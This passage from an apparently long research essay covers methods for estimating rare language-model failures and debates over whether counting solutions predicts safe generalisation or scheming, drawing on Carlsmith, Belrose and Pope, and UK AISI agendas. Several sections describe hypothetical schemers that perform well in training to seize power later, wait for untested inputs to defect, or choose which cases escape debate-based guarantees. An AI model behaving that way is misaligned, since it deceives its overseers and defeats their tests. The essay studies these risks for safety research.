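Two of their methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, needs no example of the event. It splits the model's final internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real inputs into about four billion artificial combinations. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it can fail when triggering inputs are hard to find. Wu and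 Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activity of the same small transformers. Importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens an estimated probability of zero, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depended on how heavily the evaluation penalised underestimates. Parulekar and Liu stress that their estimates are not certified bounds, partly because some of the sampled activity may not correspond to any real text.

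Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in a model's answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses tilting to find unusually difficult text from a model with eight million weights that writes children's stories. It combines samples from several strengths of tilt to estimate the normalising constants. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change.

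Long answers make this correction unstable because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 10% less likely, the weight is about 38,000.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training the altered model, a copy of the original whose weights are changed to make the rare event more likely. Their method holds the copy closer to the original when the correction weights become too unequal. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. In the setting where they could best check the results, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128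 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. In the same study, Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of the verified events rarer than about one in 100,000.

The method needs a smooth training signal that points towards the event. Such a signal is easy to define when the event is the appearance of a particular word, but harder when it is a complicated plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is interested in systems that might misbehave only when supervision would fail to catch them. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* still lists low-probability estimation as an open problem.

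In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities without sampling, by calculating how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer in a particular untrained network. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would require, their relative error was below 30% for probabilities near two in a million. They expect that trained networks would require information about the training trajectory, because training gives the weights structure that random weights lack.

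All these methods estimate a failure rate F(w) for one setting of the weights, w. The chance of a bad training run is the probability, over seeds, that F(w) exceeds some acceptable level. Even a perfect estimate of F for one network gives only a single draw from the distribution of F(w) over seeds, so it is weak evidence about whether retraining would be safe. It is still more useful than the chance of a bad run for deciding whether to release that network, because runs that never happened can't cause harm.

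Estimates of how rarely a single network fails could also help estimate the chance of a bad training run. A good low-probability estimate could distinguish a network that fails once in a billion prompts from one that fails once in a million, which a test with 1,000 prompts could not. Applied to every run, such estimates would provide the graded score that splitting and tail extrapolation need.

### Extrapolating from observed tails

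Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted rare failures from more common ones. For each prompt, they measured the probability p that a model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. They assumed that, for the riskiest prompt in a sample, −log p falls as a power of the sample size. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.001. With ten times as many prompts, −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the forecast for p is about 0.006 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

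Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the greatest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test includes scores from the extreme tail.

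We could apply the same idea to training runs by giving each network a graded score and extrapolating from the worst scores. But the ten worst of 50 runs are a fifth of the sample, which is not really an extreme tail. Extrapolation also misses any separate group of bad networks that is too rare to appear among the runs, because the other networks' scores may contain no sign of it.

### Extrapolating from small models

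Small networks take so little compute to train that we could train thousands of them, measure how often a fault occurs at several sizes, and extrapolate to larger networks. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose 1,000 runs at each width produce 100 faulty networks at width 100, ten at width 200 and one at width 300. An exponential curve through these results predicts a failure rate of 10^−10 at width 1,000. A power law through the first and last points predicts about six in a million, more than 60,000 times as high. At width 200, the power law predicts five or six failures instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

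A large-deviation theorem could justify the exponential curve, but the existing theorems for training cover only networks with one hidden layer under restrictive conditions. The extrapolation also requires the same fault to exist at every size. Zhao and colleagues found the split on English questions among six-layer networks but not among three-layer ones, so counting failing networks at the smaller size would not have revealed it.

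## Do typical-case results support safety arguments in either direction?

Typical-case reasoning appears in two opposite arguments about AI safety. One is that a trained model will be safe because almost all solutions generalise well. The other, known as the counting argument, is that training will probably produce a deceptive model because many more goals lead to deception than to honesty. Both derive the chance that training produces a property from the share of solutions that have it. Current results are not enough to make either argument sound, and the two share most of their gaps.

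### From good generalisation to safety

The reassuring argument has four premises:

1. Almost all solutions generalise well, meaning that they make few errors on new inputs similar to the training data.
2. Training picks a solution roughly at random, so it almost certainly ends at one that generalises well.
3. The training examples show the behaviour that the developers want.
4. A network that generalises well will also behave well in actual use.

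Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem on random solutions supports the first premise when a small enough teacher network could have produced the labels, but the other three premises need separate evidence.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They argue that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise the way people want, because otherwise it would have no commercial value. They put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously begin to scheme, hiding their real aims to gain power, at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument is about training itself, so it does not depend on what most solutions are like. But commercial success is mainly evidence about ordinary use, so it still has to be shown that networks would generalise as intended in unfamiliar or high-stakes situations.

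### From many goals to deception

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the counting argument in detail. A schemer, in this account, is an AI that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that is not a schemer will perform well only if it wants the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it expects that collecting coins now will help it get what it wants later. The argument then runs as follows:

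1. Only a narrow range of goals leads a non-schemer to perform well in training.
2. A very wide range of goals leads a schemer to perform well, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
3. Therefore, more of the possible high-performing models are schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step in this strict form because it assumes that training draws uniformly from all high-performing models. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob might strongly prefer one cuisine, the ratio is a poor guide to where he ate. Training might similarly be biased toward one class of model.

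Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, a training preference against them might outweigh their numbers. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps spent selecting against schemers would cancel that advantage. A very large training run may have more than a million steps.

However, training can select against schemers only if they differ from other models in a way that affects training. If two models give identical outputs, the reward does not favour either. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning that scheming requires, since a schemer has to work out why good performance serves its goal and watch for chances to defect. If this extra reasoning shifted the odds against schemers by only 0.01% per step, cancelling a ratio of 2^100 would take about 690,000 steps instead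 of 100.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which he calls unprincipled and informal. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to expect something else. Overall, Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that standard training would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. This estimate is a subjective judgement that also draws on other arguments, and he did not derive it by counting solutions.

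### Does counting also predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope object that, by the same reasoning, neural networks shouldn't be able to generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Almost none of them solves even half of the remaining problems. Based on this count, we would expect trained networks to fail on new sums, but in practice they generalise.

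We also can't explain this by supposing that networks can't represent bad functions. Belrose and Pope point to poisoned image classifiers, which did little better than chance on test images even though their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. These probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4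 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Several readers of Belrose and Pope's essay, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, defended a corrected form of counting that counts weight settings instead of functions. It favours simple functions because they leave more weights free. It can predict good generalisation, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, so the addition example does not refute it.

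The corrected count could favour either schemers or honest networks. Suppose each network stores 1,000 bits, and an honest one needs 300 of them set correctly, including 30 that specify its goal. A schemer can have any goal, which frees those 30 bits, but it needs extra bits for its strategic reasoning. If the reasoning takes 20 bits, schemers outnumber honest networks by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. If it takes 40 bits, honest networks outnumber schemers by the same factor. Nobody has measured how many bits the goal or the strategic reasoning takes in a real model.

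Carlsmith suspects that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. A capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values whether or not it schemes, so a schemer avoids only the small added complexity of connecting the right concept to its motives.

Another reply is that evidence that training avoids overfitting may have little bearing on scheming. An overfitted network fails on new test problems, but a schemer would try to pass them. To apply this evidence to schemers, we would have to identify a property that training favours and schemers lack.

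Belrose and Pope propose two such properties. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues that it could escape. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which could make long chains of strategic reasoning hard to learn. Both proposals are testable, but neither is decisive. A cue in the prompt did sharply change the behaviour of Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models, though those models were not necessarily schemers.

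*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that counting provides some evidence, but objects to confident predictions of either safety or disaster. One reader replied that friendly goals will be rare under almost any way of sampling goals, unless we build in very specific information. The author answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution made legs common. The important question is how hard it is to build a training process that selects for harmlessness, and counting possible minds does not answer it.

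### Testing the shared premises

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions but need similar support.

| What the argument needs | Reassuring argument | Counting argument |
|---|---|---|
| A distribution over solutions | almost all solutions generalise well | most high-performing solutions are schemers |
| Training that samples from it | training does not strongly favour the bad exceptions | training does not strongly favour the honest minority |
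| Realistic data | the examples show the desired behaviour | the examples fit many different goals |
| A link to behaviour on changed inputs | low test error implies safe behaviour | a schemer's goal leads to harmful actions |
| An explicit error probability | the exceptions are rare enough for the stakes | the majority is large enough to outweigh training's preferences |

The reassuring argument partly meets the first need, but only in some models. Bad solutions are extremely rare in the setting of Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, but typical solutions of the binary perceptron generalise worse than those in its rare dense regions. Researchers have not agreed on a distribution over goals. Carlsmith points out that the set of possible goals seems infinite, so a simple count would not be enough. A computer can store only finitely many weight settings, so counting them is possible in principle,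 but nobody knows what share of them would produce a model that schemes.

Evidence is mixed on whether gradient descent behaves like random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found that it resembles Bayesian sampling to a first approximation, while more direct comparisons found that it usually generalises better than a random solution. This bias is encouraging for test accuracy, but the experiments did not measure properties such as honesty. Mingard and colleagues also found that the probabilities of individual functions spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude. A majority of 2^100 to one among functions is only about 30 orders of magnitude, so it could disappear once we weight each function by its probability.

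In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) acknowledges the gap between the theory and actual training. Researchers model gradient descent as an idealised Bayesian learner, then check the resulting predictions on real networks. This is a reasonable research method, but each prediction about safety would need its own check.

Training data are a problem for both arguments. The theorems on random solutions mostly assume that a small teacher labels every example correctly, but human feedback contains systematic mistakes. Carlsmith expects careless feedback to reward AIs for appearing more aligned than they are. On new inputs, a network that generalised perfectly from such feedback would also appear more aligned than it was, so better generalisation would not make it safer.

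The counting argument requires training data that fit more than one goal, and small changes to the data can sometimes remove this ambiguity. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in about 2% of training episodes was enough to fix this. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, and a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was during training.

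Good behaviour on familiar inputs is weak evidence of good behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance on familiar data usually predicts performance on somewhat different data. But McCoy and colleagues trained networks that had similar accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences and differed widely on unfamiliar ones, and Chang and colleagues' retrained models failed on different jailbreaks. Hoogland describes a more extreme possibility, that an aligned model and a deceptive one could behave identically on the training distribution and differ only after deployment.

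The counting argument also needs a link from goals to behaviour, which Belrose and Pope dispute. They regard goals as a way to summarise patterns of behaviour, and doubt that training will produce a separate "goal slot" that controls everything else. They describe a hospital planning system that generates many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a lawsuit. Searching more plans would mostly turn up ones that fool the predictor, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The example shows that a system with an internal objective need not form coherent plans to pursue it, but a more capable system might, as people do.

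### What an explicit bound would require

We can combine the reassuring argument's premises into one inequality. Let ε be an acceptable error rate on the test distribution, and η the share of solutions whose error rate is higher. Suppose training is at most K times as likely as random sampling to end at one of these bad solutions, and no input is more than w times as likely in use as in testing. Then

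P(at least one error in n uses) ≤ Kη + nwε.

The first term bounds the chance of a bad training run, and the second bounds the chance that an acceptable network makes an error. A result showing only that η tends to zero gives no value for either term.

In the earlier example of Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, η is small enough to make the first term negligible even for an enormous K. But a solution in that example counts as bad only if its error rate is at least 10%, so ε is 0.1 and the second term reaches 1 after ten uses. For the same network, which has only 100 inputs, the theorem would require about 2.8 trillion training examples to guarantee an error rate below one in a billion with 99% probability.

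The other two numbers are harder to obtain. Nobody has a useful bound on K for gradient descent in large networks. If people use a model on inputs that could never occur in testing, w is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee. A schemer that waited for such an input would pass every test drawn from the test distribution.

The counting argument has no corresponding calculation. Its conclusion depends on the ratio of schemers to other models, divided by how strongly training favours the others, and neither number is known.

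### Learning mechanics

Better theories of training could supply some of these missing numbers. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. They want it to predict coarse statistics of training, and they prioritise accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case bounds. One of their stated goals is to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work".

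The clearest practical success of typical-case theory so far is in setting learning rates. In the maximal update parameterisation, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as a network gets wider, so developers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Typical-case theory suits this task because a developer who gets a poor result can adjust the learning rate and try again. Exceptions to the theory matter more when a safety argument relies on one training run.

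Simon and colleagues think a theory would help safety mainly by making the technology easier to describe and oversee. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter. In an interview in Imbue's *learning mechanics*, Daniel Kunin, a co-author of the paper, also lists safety among the reasons to develop a theory.

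Critics object that learning mechanics does not try to explain which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it cannot be used to audit that network. They add that it has had little practical effect beyond rules for scaling up training, which engineers can also find through experiments or simpler calculations. The first objection describes the programme's scope fairly. Simon and colleagues say that the theory should not try to describe everything, and they expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. A network with a planted backdoor could well be one of these cases.

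Their answer is a division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and circuits inside trained networks, to biology. Learning mechanics could support interpretability in two ways. It could explain how internal mechanisms form during training, and it could test assumptions that interpretability researchers often take for granted:

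- features correspond to directions in a network's internal activity
- each mechanism occupies a limited part of the network
- each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs
- complex computations are built from simpler parts

The third assumption matters most for rare behaviour. A feature active on one input in a million hardly affects the averages learning mechanics predicts, but an interpretability tool might still find it. If the theory could show when this assumption holds, it would help researchers judge how much to trust a search that finds nothing, but they would still have to do the search.

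Most of this support has yet to be developed. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features, a theory of natural data, and the relation between finite and infinite networks among their open problems. They also report that separately trained large models often develop similar internal representations, which would help theorists apply results from one model to another. But the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it, and similar representations do not guarantee the same behaviour on rare inputs.

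### Different outcomes from the same training

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda for its Alignment Project, starts from the observation that networks with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions in different training runs. Some memorise while others generalise, and some might develop deceptive tendencies while others do not. Repeated-training experiments on grammar and nested parentheses have already shown that networks can learn different rules, but whether they can also differ in deception remains to be investigated.

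The agenda proposes a "phase diagram" of training, by analogy with the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. Researchers would need to find out:

- which measurable quantities distinguish the outcomes
- which choices of initial weights, learning rate and data order lead to each outcome
- whether developers can monitor these quantities during a large run
- whether a single intervention at the right moment is enough to change the outcome, or training needs continuous correction

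A phase diagram would be a better starting point for safety arguments than a count of solutions. If 5% of runs led to a dangerous outcome, that figure would matter however much of weight space the dangerous solutions occupied. UK AISI also asks how much of the variation in generalisation comes from random initial weights, and in which simple settings a failure on unfamiliar inputs is the most probable result of training. Such a failure would be typical, so a typical-case theory could predict it. Reinforcement learning makes these questions harder because the model's behaviour changes the data it learns from.

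UK AISI warns that safety arguments based on average behaviour do not give high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. This applies even to some of the more promising methods for supervising advanced AI, such as certain forms of debate between AI systems. These forms of debate come with proofs that a model will be honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, provided that training converges well enough, but an attacker or a scheming model might be able to choose which cases are the exceptions.

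The agenda therefore covers what developers can do about the remaining cases. They might limit what a system can do when it fails, let it decline questions it is unsure about, or check each proposed action before the system carries it out. The agenda also includes the question of whether theory can bound the harm a single error could cause, given how much influence an attacker has. Such a bound would be useful even if nobody could calculate how often training produces a dangerous network.
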